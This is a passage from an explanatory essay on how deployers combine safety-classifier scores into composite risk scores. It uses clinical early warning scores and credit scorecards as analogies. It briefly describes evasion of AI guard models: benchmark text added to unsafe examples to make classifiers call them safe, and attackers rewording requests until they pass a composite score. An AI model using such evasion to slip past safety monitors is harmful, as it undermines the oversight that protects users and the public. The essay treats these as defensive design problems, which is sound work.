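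The unit an evaluator counts can matter as much as the mix of categories. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examines a guard model on records of AI agents at work. The model's F1 score was 0.902 when each step counted equally and 0.719 when each complete interaction did. Harmful interactions averaged 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7, so harmful content made up 72% of the steps but only 37% of the interactions. This change in the mix probably explains much of the fall in F1, since balanced accuracy, which weights the harmful and harmless classes equally, rose slightly from 0.754 to 0.776.

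Reporting results by category helps keep a single score from hiding rare severe failures, which is why *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice to industrial plants, recommends counting failures by type of case. But a category with ten examples can't support a strong conclusion. Lonkar gives the standard formula for the highest error rate still plausible after n independent tests without an error. At 95% confidence, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A system that catches all ten weapons requests in a test could still miss up to 26% of such requests in the long run. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take 299 weapons requests without a miss.

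### What GuardSet-X found about severity

In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in one test that guard models were strongest on the most severe harms. They built a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples from over 150 published safety policies and used it to test 19 guard models. They also added text to unsafe examples to trick five of the better models into calling them safe.

In the part of the benchmark based on the EU AI Act, these attacks succeeded less often in high-severity categories. Against WildGuard, they almost never worked for practices the Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, but worked noticeably more often in less strictly regulated categories, such as insurance bias. Kang and colleagues suggest that the severe categories have clearer meanings, which makes the models' decisions harder to change.

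This is limited evidence about weapons or other catastrophic harms, because severity here means how strictly one law treats a practice, not how much damage it could do. The test also included only examples that all five models had flagged before the attack, so it measured how well detection holds up under attack and left out harmful content that the models miss even without one. In BingoGuard's test, LlamaGuard2 detected fewer of the most severe answers than of those one level below.

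GuardSet-X gives strong evidence that classifier performance varies by category. On rules for Instagram, the models' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. LlamaGuard 4 scored 83.5 out of 100 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on the EU AI Act. On social media content, the models' average recall was 0.479, so they missed about half of the violations. A deployer can't infer from a category's severity whether a classifier handles it well, and has to test each category separately.

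### The maximum and power means

Taking the maximum prevents offsetting, because low scores can't lower a high one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses this method for its Air Quality Index. According to EPA's *About Air Data Reports*, the index is the highest of the individual pollutants' values, and the pollutant with that value is listed as the "main pollutant". This works because the values share a scale of health categories, from "good" to "hazardous". Raw probabilities of toxicity and of help with weapons have no such common scale, so the maximum still puts A above B.

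A *power mean* is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. For n signals x₁ to xₙ with equal weights, it is

M = [(x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)

A power p of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and the result approaches the maximum as p grows. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues use powers below 1, which emphasize low scores, because high scores are good in their indices. At a power of 4, a small increase in B's weapons score of 0.50 raises the result (0.50/0.10)³ = 125 times as much as the same increase in its jailbreak score of 0.10.

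| Power | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Power means reduce eclipsing. The combined score for the request with a weapons score of 0.95 and 12 scores of 0 rises from 0.07 with the ordinary mean to 0.50 at a power of 4. But A still ranks above B at every power in the table, because the formula doesn't weight weapons help more heavily than insults.

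Adding severities as weights doesn't fully solve this, because the power shrinks small probabilities. Request C has a 3% chance of seeking weapons help. At a power of 4, its weapons term is 1,000 × 0.03⁴ = 0.0008, while A's toxicity term alone is 1 × 0.70⁴ = 0.24. A then ranks above C, although C's expected harm is about eight times as high. The deployer should multiply each probability by its severity before applying the power.

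Another option is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to combine four measures of a model's reasoning, so that three good scores can't make up for one near zero. The paper rejects taking the minimum score because a single miscalibrated measure could then determine the result.

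When each safety score is one minus the risk, the geometric mean ranks requests exactly as the at-least-one rule does, because both depend on the same product, so it also puts A above B. A single low score doesn't pull the mean down much unless it is almost exactly zero. For example, a request with a 99% chance of seeking weapons help and no risk on 12 other signals has a geometric mean of 0.70, which looks fairly safe.

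### Alarms from many small risks

Rules that prevent eclipsing can cause ambiguity instead. Suppose ten categories each score 0.08, and the deployer considers any score below 0.10 acceptable. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A service that reviews requests above 0.50 would review this one, even though each category's score is acceptable.

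The alarm is correct if the scores are calibrated and independent, but if all ten classifiers are reacting to the same swear word, the true probability could be as low as 8%. The alarm's importance also depends on how severe the harms are. If an insult has a severity of 1 and weapons help has a severity of 1,000, ten possible harms at 8% each give an expected harm of 0.8 when all are as mild as an insult, which is less than one certain insult, and 800 when all are as severe as weapons help.

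Air pollution researchers face a similar choice. *Health risk assessment of air pollution in Xinjiang, Northwest China* describes an index that squares the value for each pollutant, adds the squares and takes the square root. Earlier studies recommended powers between 2 and 3, but researchers still disagree about which is best. The index uses the same health categories as an ordinary air quality index, so three pollutants at 60, each "moderate", would combine to 104, which is "unhealthy for sensitive groups". That would be a false alarm if breathing all three is no worse than breathing one.

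### Severity weights and false readings

Expected harm ranks B far above A, which no reasonable choice of power could do. It is the best of these remedies for ranking requests, but a large severity also magnifies small errors in the scores. With a severity of 1,000, a weapons score of 0.001 adds 1 point, the same amount that certain toxicity adds.

Suppose the true chance that a recipe question is a request for weapons help is one in a million, but the classifier returns 0.005 because the recipe mentions a pressure cooker. The question gets 5 points instead of 0.001 and ranks above every ordinary insult. If 1% of 100,000 daily requests have false readings of this size, 1,000 harmless requests rank ahead of the insults in the queue each day.

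Few deployers could check calibration at such low scores, because they would have to label too many requests. A practical alternative is to group all scores below the lowest level they have checked and give every request in the group the same measured average. Small differences between those scores then can't change the ranking, but a very weak sign of real risk would have no effect either.

Lowering the severity to reduce false alarms would be a mistake if 1,000 is the deployer's honest estimate. It would also reduce the score of requests like B, where the warning is strong.

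### Single-signal triggers

A *single-signal trigger* acts on a request when one component score is extreme, regardless of the composite score. The flag-if-any rule gives every category a threshold, whereas a deployer can set triggers for only the few most severe categories and use the composite for the rest.

A score can account for this by letting its most critical component limit the total. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that grades records of AI agents' work. It takes a weighted average of several checks, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, but caps the final grade at the lowest grade on any critical check. For a risk score, the equivalent is the higher of the weighted average and the weapons score. With the weights from the earlier example, B then rises from 0.29 to 0.50, while A stays at 0.25.

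This doesn't help with C, whose weapons score is only 0.03. A trigger needs its own threshold to catch a small chance of a severe harm. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) separates the two more completely. It measures an agent's readiness for release with a geometric mean, but if the agent breaks a hard rule, such as a ban on a certain use, the score drops to just below the level needed for review, regardless of the mean. Similarly, a deployer could send every request with a weapons score of at least 0.01 to review, which would catch both B and C.

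Ovalle and colleagues' results suggest that such triggers would work better for some categories than others. Using the same threshold, they compared the share of harmful requests caught by any of the 14 scores with the share caught by the score for the request's own category.

| Category | Any score | Own category's score |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% | 59.2% |
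| Illegal activities | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 74.0% |

For weapons, a trigger on the category's own score would lose very little. For illegal activities, it would miss many requests that related categories such as fraud catch. Ovalle and colleagues recommend using the highest score for general review, and separate thresholds where different harms need different actions. A lower threshold for chemical weapons might catch more than 59.2%, but with more false alarms.

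### Why a composite can rank but not certify

The case for adding triggers to a composite is that ranking requests and declaring one of them safe are different tasks. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. To certify a request as safe is to confirm that its estimated risk is within the limit for every severe category.
2. A composite gives the same value to requests with very different risks. With the earlier weights, a certain insult and a 20% chance of weapons help both score 0.10.
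3. A passing composite therefore confirms the limits only if every request that exceeds a limit also fails the composite.
4. Composites in practical use usually don't guarantee this.

A passing composite score therefore doesn't certify that a request is safe. Ranking requests for review demands less of the score, because a misplaced request may only wait longer, as long as reviewers eventually reach it. If a service allows everything outside the top 200, it is using the ranking to certify the rest as safe. Lonkar similarly concludes that a score may rank document systems that have met every critical requirement but "should not determine feasibility".

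The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. An expected-harm score has no negative terms, so if weapons help has a severity of 1,000, a total below 10 guarantees a weapons score below 0.01. A fixed threshold of 10 therefore does limit weapons risk.

But the limit is easy to change by accident. If someone halves the severity of weapons help to 500, the permitted risk doubles to 2%. If the threshold depends on how many requests reviewers can read, it changes with traffic. On a day when the 200th request in the queue has 50 points, a request with a 4% chance of seeking weapons help gets through. A credit for trusted customers would remove the guarantee entirely, because it subtracts points from the score. A separate trigger keeps the limit at 1% despite all these changes.

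Triggers rely on estimated risk, so a request that sets off none of them may still be harmful. About 39% of chemical weapons requests fell below the threshold used by Ovalle and colleagues on all 14 scores. A trigger can keep the composite from hiding a high individual score, but it can't catch a request that every classifier scored low.

### The cost in reviewers' time

The best objection to single-signal triggers is that they use reviewers' time, which could prevent more harm elsewhere. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 seek weapons help, and its reviewers can read 200. A trigger that catches 80% of the weapons requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others produces about 580 flags a day, almost three times what the reviewers can read. If the service used 14 triggers with that false-positive rate and independent errors, about 6,800 harmless requests a day would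 need review. Hospitals have had to weigh the same tradeoff, because some early warning scores include such triggers.

Even with a good classifier, catching more unsafe requests can mean flagging many more safe ones. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed their model to flag 10% of safe requests instead of 5%, recall rose from 78.6% to 88.6%. At 100,000 requests a day, that change would add about 5,000 false alarms daily.

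Let L be the harm of an error, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that an error remains after review. By Lonkar's rule, review is better than automatic acceptance if the chance of an error is greater than r + c/L. Suppose r is 0.001 and c is 2, twice the harm of an insult. For weapons help, with L = 1,000, review is worthwhile above a probability of 0.003. For toxicity, with L = 1, it is never worthwhile, because the probability would have to exceed 2.001. The objection is therefore a good reason to omit a trigger for toxicity, but not for weapons.

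When reviewers have no spare time, each new review displaces another, so c includes the harm that the displaced review would have prevented. If that harm is 30 points, c is 30 and the break-even probability rises to 0.031, so Request C, at 0.03, would no longer qualify.

If there are too few reviewers, it is better to raise the trigger's threshold or change what the trigger does than to let the composite decide alone. Raising the threshold to 0.031 accepts more risk, but it does so through an explicit number that people can question. The trigger can also send requests to a second classifier first, as Anthropic's two-stage system does. If the second classifier keeps 90% of the 80 weapons requests and 10% of the 500 false alarms, reviewers get about 122 requests a day, which they can handle. However, the second classifier would let through eight weapons requests that the trigger had caught.

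## Evidence from clinical early warning scores

Hospitals have for years used composite scores together with triggers that respond to a single signal. They also record which patients later die, so researchers can measure a trigger's benefits and drawbacks. An *early warning score* is the sum of points given for abnormal vital signs, and it helps staff notice when a patient is getting worse. Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, estimate that hospitals use such scores hundreds of millions of times a year. The UK introduced its National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and a revised version, NEWS2, in 2017.

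### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a response

A nurse measures six vital signs and notes whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each sign gets 0 to 3 points and extra oxygen gets 2, so the total ranges from 0 to 20. The bands below come from *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020).

| Vital sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
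|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (usual scale) | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Confused or less responsive |
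| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The total determines how often staff check the patient and who comes to the bedside. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls a total of 5 the key threshold for an urgent response. It also has a single-signal trigger, a "red score", for any one sign that gets 3 points. The college's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) gives the details:

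| Score | Minimum frequency of checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse decides whether to do more |
| 3 on any one sign | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team, which reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | Every hour | Urgent assessment by clinicians trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

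Two hypothetical patients show why the trigger exists. Patient D has several mild abnormalities, and patient E has one extreme reading. Both are alert and breathing without supplemental oxygen.

| Vital sign | Patient D | Points | Patient E | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 98% | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 82 | 3 |
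| Pulse | 98 | 1 | 84 | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 | 1 | 36.8 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 3 |

D gets an urgent assessment, although none of D's readings would be alarming on its own. E might wait four hours or more for the next check if only the total counted, but the trigger shortens that to an hour and brings in the medical team.

NEWS2 eclipses E's low blood pressure because it caps each vital sign at 3 points. The pressure could fall from 82 to 60 without adding a point, and no single vital sign can reach the threshold of 5, whereas one critical match in the Core Rule Set can. E's normal readings don't cancel the low blood pressure, because NEWS2 has no negative points.

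### What the trigger added in Portsmouth

The clinicians who developed NEWS chose the single-sign trigger by consensus, without data showing that a 3 on one sign was as dangerous as a total of 5. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, tested the trigger on 942,887 complete sets of vital signs from 45,678 stays at a hospital trust in Portsmouth. For each set, they checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly went to intensive care in the next 24 hours. The hospital required staff to escalate only at a total of 6 or more, so the trigger hadn't affected anyone's care.

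The risk of these outcomes roughly doubled with each extra point. Doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, so NEWS points behave much like independent evidence on that scale. If a 3 on one sign meant no more than its three points, patients with a total of 3 should have about a quarter of the odds of patients with a total of 5, and patients with a total of 4 about half. For totals that included a single 3, the actual figures were 0.26 and 0.53. Patients with a 3 on one sign had a somewhat higher risk than patients with the same total and no 3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

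The trigger therefore mostly added patients at lower risk:

| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations per day | 220 | 307 |
| Adverse outcomes detected per day | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Share of adverse outcomes detected | 93.6% | 96.3% |

Adding the trigger raised escalations by 40% and detected outcomes by 3%. With the total score alone, staff would respond to about 74 escalations for each outcome detected. The trigger added 87 escalations a day and detected one more outcome about every 11 days, or roughly one per 970 extra escalations. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the extra work was out of proportion to the benefit and could make staff tired of alarms or draw doctors away from sicker patients.

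The trigger's benefit looks larger when compared with what the total missed. Missed outcomes fell from 6.4% to 3.7%, so the trigger caught about four in ten of the cases that the total alone would have missed. The gain was also larger for cardiac arrest, the rarest of the three outcomes, where detection rose by 5.1 percentage points.

One exception was a temperature of 35.0°C or less, which gets 3 points and carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5. This sign was rare. Reduced consciousness was a much more common reason for a 3 and might be more useful in practice, but its risk wasn't significantly higher than that of a total score of 5.

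Jarvis and colleagues suggested keeping single-sign triggers but with more extreme cut-offs, perhaps set for each sign at the level where the risk matches that of a total score of 5. Another option was to keep the hourly checks after a score of 3 on one sign but not call a doctor for that reason alone.

The study covers one hospital trust, and the records can't show what would have happened without treatment. Staff who were worried could call for help at any score. If a very low blood pressure worried them more than several slightly abnormal readings, they may have treated those patients sooner and prevented some deaths. A single 3 would then look safer in the data than it was.

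### Further tests of single-sign triggers

A second English hospital had a similar result with NEWS2. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, examined admissions to a Birmingham hospital between November 2018 and July 2019. They took the first score from each 24 hours of a patient's stay and checked whether the patient died or was admitted to intensive care in the following 24 hours. They excluded scores from patients with an order not to attempt resuscitation, who accounted for most deaths. That left 258,678 scores and 580 events.

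| Rule | Alerts | Events detected | Extra alerts per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | – |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 21,833 | 288 | 402 |
| Total of 4 or more | 26,484 | 318 | 254 |

The last column, calculated from their counts, compares each looser rule with a total of 5 or more. Lowering the threshold to 4 produced fewer alerts per extra event found than adding the trigger did. The trigger's figure is imprecise because it found only 20 extra events, but a hospital with spare staff would probably have done better by lowering the threshold than by adding the trigger.

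Single-sign rules used without a score also do badly on hospital wards. In *A comparison of the ability of the physiological components*, Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016) used 2,245,778 sets of vital signs from Portsmouth to compare NEWS with 44 sets of criteria for calling an emergency team, most of them based on one extreme reading. Some of the criteria detected more adverse outcomes than a NEWS total of 7, but they also raised more alerts. NEWS needed fewer alerts than any of the 44 to detect the same share of outcomes. Smith helped develop NEWS and Prytherch helped validate it, so an independent comparison deserves more weight.

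In *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) calculated five scores for 1,487,263 hospital stays in California and Illinois and measured how well each patient's highest score predicted death in hospital.

| Score | AUROC, California | AUROC, Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| qSOFA (for infection) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
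| SIRS (for infection) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Between the Flags (single signs) | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The single-sign system came last, though part of the gap may reflect the measure, because AUROC tends to favour scores with many levels over rules with only a few possible results. The Portsmouth comparison avoids this problem by measuring the number of alerts needed to reach the same detection rate. Neither study tests a score with added triggers, which is the design NEWS2 uses.

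Engebretsen and colleagues found a more favourable result for single signs in an Oslo emergency department. They studied 1,586 seriously ill patients, 154 of whom died in hospital or within 30 days. Under the department's own criteria, any one extreme reading was enough to call a team. Several limits were far beyond the point where NEWS2 gives 3 points, such as more than 40 breaths a minute instead of 25, or a temperature below 32°C instead of 35.0°C or less. The study therefore partly tests the more extreme cut-offs suggested in Portsmouth.

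After adjustment for age, other illnesses and the care they received, patients who met any of the Oslo criteria had 1.69 times the odds of death (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.71), and those with a NEWS2 total above 6 had 1.64 times the odds (1.01 to 2.67). Given these wide intervals, the difference is far too small to show that single signs are better than a total. Before adjustment, NEWS2 had the higher odds ratio, at 2.77 compared with 1.82 for the Oslo criteria.

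NEWS2 also did better on simple counts. The single-sign criteria flagged 497 patients, including 79 of the 154 who died. A NEWS2 total above 6 flagged 653 patients, including 112 who died, so it identified more of the patients who died, and a slightly larger share of its flags were correct. NEWS2 was also significantly better at separating patients who died from those who survived, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.57, although both figures are poor.

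The best evidence for the Oslo criteria concerns urgent treatment, such as ventilation. After adjustment, patients who met the criteria had 3.27 times the odds of needing it, compared with 2.26 to 2.62 times for those who met the various NEWS2 thresholds. Engebretsen and colleagues suggest that some patients have only one failing organ, which limits their NEWS2 total but still requires immediate care. They recommend keeping the single-sign criteria and considering a NEWS2 total above 4 as an additional trigger.

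### One set of cut-offs for different patients

The same reading can mean different things in different patients. In type II respiratory failure, which often affects people with chronic lung disease, the blood contains too much carbon dioxide. Giving too much oxygen can make this worse, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92% in these patients. The original NEWS gave them risk points even when they were at their target, so NEWS2 added a second oxygen scale for them.

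The second scale can reverse which of two oxygen readings counts as more serious. A saturation of 90% on ordinary air gets 3 points on the usual scale and none on the second. A saturation of 97% with extra oxygen gets 2 points in total on the usual scale, all for the oxygen supply, but 5 on the second, which is enough to trigger an urgent response even if every other sign is normal.

Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019) found in *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* that this correction made predictions worse. They used records of 251,266 admissions to five hospitals, of which 48,898 were for patients at risk of type II respiratory failure. In that group, the AUROC for death within 24 hours fell from 0.881 with NEWS to 0.860 with NEWS2. At a threshold of 5, the share of deaths detected fell from 78.5% to 73.2%, and false alarms rose slightly.

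Among the 1,394 admissions with confirmed type II respiratory failure, detection fell from 90.7% to 80.9%, but so did false alarms, from 42.2% to 31.2% of readings not followed by death. If staff used the second scale by mistake on patients without this risk, false alarms would roughly double, from 6.4% to 12.6%. The scale might still have prevented harm by discouraging staff from giving too much oxygen, a benefit that comparing predictions can't measure.

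Early warning scores can be less accurate for older patients. *One Score Fits All?* (Maccauro, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of these scores in emergency patients over 65. In one study, NEWS2 predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.70 in frail patients over 75 and 0.88 in younger patients. If someone has long-standing high blood pressure, their pressure can drop dangerously and still be in the normal range. For example, a fall in systolic pressure from a usual 160 to 115 gets no points. Older people are also less likely to develop a fever or a fast pulse when seriously ill.

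The developers of NEWS left age out because adding it barely improved the AUROC. But AUROC measures ranking, not calibration, and a Danish study in the review found that NEWS underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80. A later score that adds age and sex to recalibrated NEWS points had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.82 for NEWS.

### Equal totals with different death rates

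The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness after an injury, is a simpler example of how adding scores loses information. It adds scores for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6), so 120 possible combinations produce only 13 totals, from 3 to 15. A total of 4 can come from a slight response in the eyes, speech or movement, with no response in the other two.

*Those who speak survive*, a study of trauma patients, cites earlier evidence that different combinations of component scores with the same total have different death rates. It also cites studies in which the movement score alone predicted survival about as well as the full total. The other two components added little to the prediction there, though they can change the total considerably.

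*Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores* gives death rates by component for a national group of injured patients. Among those whose worst injury was to the head, 63.5% of patients with no response of any kind died. The rate was 53.8% at the first step up in movement and 34.8% at the first step up in eye opening. The steps within each component were regrouped for the analysis, so these aren't death rates for patients with equal standard totals, but they suggest that one point can mean quite different things depending on which component it comes from. The paper concludes that the scale is reliable enough to separate mild, moderate and severe injuries, but recommends extreme caution about attaching a death rate to each total.

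### How well researchers have tested these scores

Many early warning scores rest on weak studies. Gerry and colleagues reviewed 95 articles that developed or tested one, and rated all 95 at high risk of bias. The studies commonly had too few patients with bad outcomes or discarded incomplete records. Of 84 tests on new data, 69 measured how well the score ranked patients by risk, but only 13 checked calibration. Only nine of the 34 newly developed scores came with enough detail to calculate an individual patient's risk.

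A NEWS2 total doesn't predict what share of patients will die, so a hospital has no built-in probabilities to check. It can still count the outcomes at each total, as the Portsmouth team did, and repeat the count when its patients or treatments change.

The sepsis model from Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, shows how much local testing matters. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, done when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis.

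A widely used sepsis prediction tool had an AUROC of 0.63 when a Michigan team tested it, while its developer had reported 0.77 to 0.83, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Part of the difference may arise because the developer based its definition of sepsis on treatment, whereas the Michigan team used diagnostic criteria.

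Treatment also affected the model's inputs, which included whether a patient had received antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later evaluation that used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The model did no better than chance on those data. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. A request score could have the same flaw if one of its signals were an account's record of earlier blocks, because the score could then look accurate mainly by repeating past decisions.

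The second version of Epic's sepsis model is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one in every health system. But the scores still weren't comparable between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

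Even these results leave out some of the hardest cases. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### Whether the scores improve outcomes

Predicting that a patient will get worse helps only if staff can respond in time and have a treatment that works. Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* reviewed studies that introduced both an early warning score and a specialist response team. Four randomised trials with 455,226 participants found little or no difference in hospital deaths, although Cochrane rated this evidence low certainty.

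The strongest evidence came from one trial with 364,094 participants, which measured unexpected cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and deaths as a single outcome. The odds ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16), which is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. A non-randomised study found a more encouraging odds ratio of 0.85, but its hospitals may have differed in other ways.

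Reviews of surgical patients show a similar pattern. In *The effect of early warning scoring systems on adverse outcome*, three of eight studies found significantly lower mortality with an early warning score. One reported 74% fewer deaths within six days of surgery, an implausibly large effect for a change in monitoring, and didn't adjust for patients' other illnesses. Both randomised studies had a high risk of bias because staff knew which group each patient was in.

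*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) combined 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. In emergency departments, NEWS predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.88, but the effect of using early warning scores on patients' outcomes remained uncertain. A randomised trial of an AI-based score in four South Korean hospitals finished recruiting in March 2026. The first results are expected to be submitted in 2027, according to the protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

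These trials tested the score and the response together, so they can't show which one failed. A good score might achieve little if doctors arrive late, or if nurses would have noticed the same patients anyway. A service that sends requests to human review has much the same problem, though one that blocks them automatically doesn't depend on a person responding.

### What carries over to scoring requests

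Adding up points works well for vital signs because they all predict the same outcome. A fast pulse and low blood pressure are both evidence that the patient may soon die. The closest equivalent among safety classifiers is a set of detectors for one harm, such as two weapons classifiers. For those, the hospital studies support relying mainly on the combined score, with a separate trigger only for very extreme scores from a single detector.

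The Portsmouth results are much weaker evidence against a weapons trigger in a composite that also includes toxicity. The Portsmouth trigger found one extra adverse outcome per 970 escalations, compared with one per 74 for the total score, and the comparison was fair because the outcomes were equally serious. If a weapons trigger also found one real case per 970 reviews, then with the earlier severities of 1,000 for weapons help and 1 for an insult, each review would prevent about as much harm as stopping one insult. A toxicity trigger with the same yield would prevent a thousandth of that.

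The researchers' method for testing the trigger applies to safety classifiers better than their conclusion about it does. A deployer can count the extra reviews the trigger causes for each extra harmful request it finds, then compare that with the same count for lowering the composite score's threshold. The results for older patients and for Epic's model are also a reason to repeat the count for each language and type of customer.

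Hospitals get more chances to catch a problem than a service that judges each request once. Staff took the Portsmouth patients' vital signs about 21 times per stay on average. A total of 5 or more detected 93.6% of adverse outcomes when all of those readings were used, but only 70.5% when Jarvis and colleagues drew one random reading per stay. With one reading, adding the trigger raised detection to 75.2%, a larger gain than with repeated readings, but escalations rose by 51%. If a safety score misses a harmful request, the service may already have given a harmful answer by the time the user sends another.

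Hospitals also learn what happened to their patients, whereas a deployer rarely finds out whether someone used an answer to hurt people, and a blocked request has no outcome to observe. The deployer's labels usually come from reviewers or other models, so testing a request score against them may measure agreement with their judgement instead of harm prevented.

The most important difference from clinical scoring is that attackers can adapt to the score by rewording a request until it passes, while a patient's vital signs don't change to avoid points. If a composite score lets through requests that score high on weapons help and low on everything else, attackers who discover this can send more of them. A separate trigger for high weapons scores could therefore be worth having even if it would have caught almost nothing in last month's traffic.

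## Evidence from credit scoring

By the 1970s, most national lenders in the US were using credit scores, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). A credit score is also a composite score, but lenders usually learn within a year or two which approved loans went bad.

### Building a small scorecard

A *scorecard* is a table that gives an applicant points for each fact in the application. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Borrowers repaid 9,000 of them (the good loans) and defaulted on 1,000 (the bad loans). The lender builds a scorecard from two variables in four steps:

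1. Divide each variable into ranges, called bins.
2. Calculate each bin's *weight of evidence*, the natural logarithm of its share of all good loans divided by its share of all bad loans. Borrowers with no missed payments account for 80% of the good loans and 40% of the bad ones, so their weight of evidence is ln(0.80/0.40) = 0.69.
3. Replace each borrower's data with these values and fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the log-odds of repayment.
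4. Convert the log-odds to points.

| Bin | Good loans | Bad loans | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 7,200 | 400 | 0.69 | +18 |
| One missed payment | 1,350 | 300 | −0.69 | −18 |
| Two or more | 450 | 300 | −1.79 | −47 |
| Oldest account under 2 years | 1,800 | 400 | −0.69 | −16 |
| Oldest account 2–7 years | 3,600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Oldest account 8 years or more | 3,600 | 200 | 0.69 | +16 |

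If the two variables were independent among good loans and among bad ones, the regression would give both a weight of 1, and the scorecard would simply add up the evidence. In practice they overlap, so suppose the regression gives

log-odds of repayment = 2.2 + 0.9 × (missed payments) + 0.8 × (account age)

where each bracket stands for that variable's weight of evidence.

The points scale is a matter of convention. This lender wants 600 points to mean odds of repayment of 30 to 1, and 20 more points to double the odds. The factor is then 20/ln 2 = 28.85, the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9, and

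score = 501.9 + 28.85 × log-odds of repayment

Every applicant starts with 501.9 + 28.85 × 2.2 = 565 points and gains or loses the points in the table. Someone with one missed payment and a five-year-old account gets 565 − 18 + 0 = 547, which means odds of about 4.8 to 1 against default, or a 17% chance of default. The lowest possible score is 502, which means close to even odds.

The Federal Reserve built a real scorecard in much the same way from a sample of 301,536 credit records. It started with 312 variables and used 19 in the final model. For each of the 312, it tried every way of splitting the range in two, kept the split that best predicted repayment, and repeated this until no further split was statistically significant. It also rejected splits that would make risk rise and then fall along the range. A safety team with few harmful examples could use the same restriction to stop a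 higher weapons signal from lowering the risk score by chance.

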